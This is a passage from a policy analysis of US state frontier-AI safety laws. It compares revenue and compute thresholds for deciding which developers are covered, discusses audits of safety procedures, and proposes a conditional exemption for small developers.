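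Cheaper chips will still bring more large companies above the compute threshold. The state laws count all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, so a carmaker or a bank can pass the size test before it trains a model. Anthropic's AI revenue threshold would exclude most such companies, but AI revenue is harder to calculate. A company that uses a model to choose which ads to show would have to work out how much of its advertising revenue came from AI.

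### When a missed developer matters

According to an October 2025 analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the main reason to combine revenue with compute is to concentrate the law's duties on the largest developers and the models most likely to cause a catastrophe, while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems. An earlier Carnegie Endowment piece (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 feared its fixed threshold would come to cover routine AI development and miss smaller, more efficient models. A revenue test addresses only the first concern, and only for companies below the revenue limit.

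Revenue is also easier to check than training cost. Companies already calculate gross revenue for tax authorities and investors, and the figure does not depend on the price of a chip-hour or the choice of a substitute chip. A developer trying to stay below a revenue threshold would have to give up sales or conceal them, which is harder than choosing a favourable rental price.

The strongest argument against a revenue test is that a model's danger has little to do with its developer's revenue. Companies earning $450 million and $550 million can release equally capable models but have very different duties. The smaller company may also have fewer people working on security, so exempting it could leave the company that is easier to attack with less protection.

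How serious this gap is depends on what the law requires. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as a way to get evidence about AI risks from the companies that hold much of the technical expertise. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. If a law mainly gathers evidence, missing a small developer, as SB 1047's cost test would have done, does limited damage.

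Illinois and the FRONTIER Act call for checks on a company's safety procedures as well as evidence. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows its own procedures, and organisations licensed under the FRONTIER Act would judge whether those procedures are adequate. Reports from larger companies can't replace these checks on an exempt developer.

*Trust but Verify* lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The Department of Technology could recommend keeping the revenue threshold but making the exemption for small developers conditional. A small developer above the FLOP threshold would have its model tested for dangerous abilities, and would take on the full duties only if the test found them. The public or pooled funding that Anthropic proposes for independent evaluators could pay for the test,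 so the developer would not have to.
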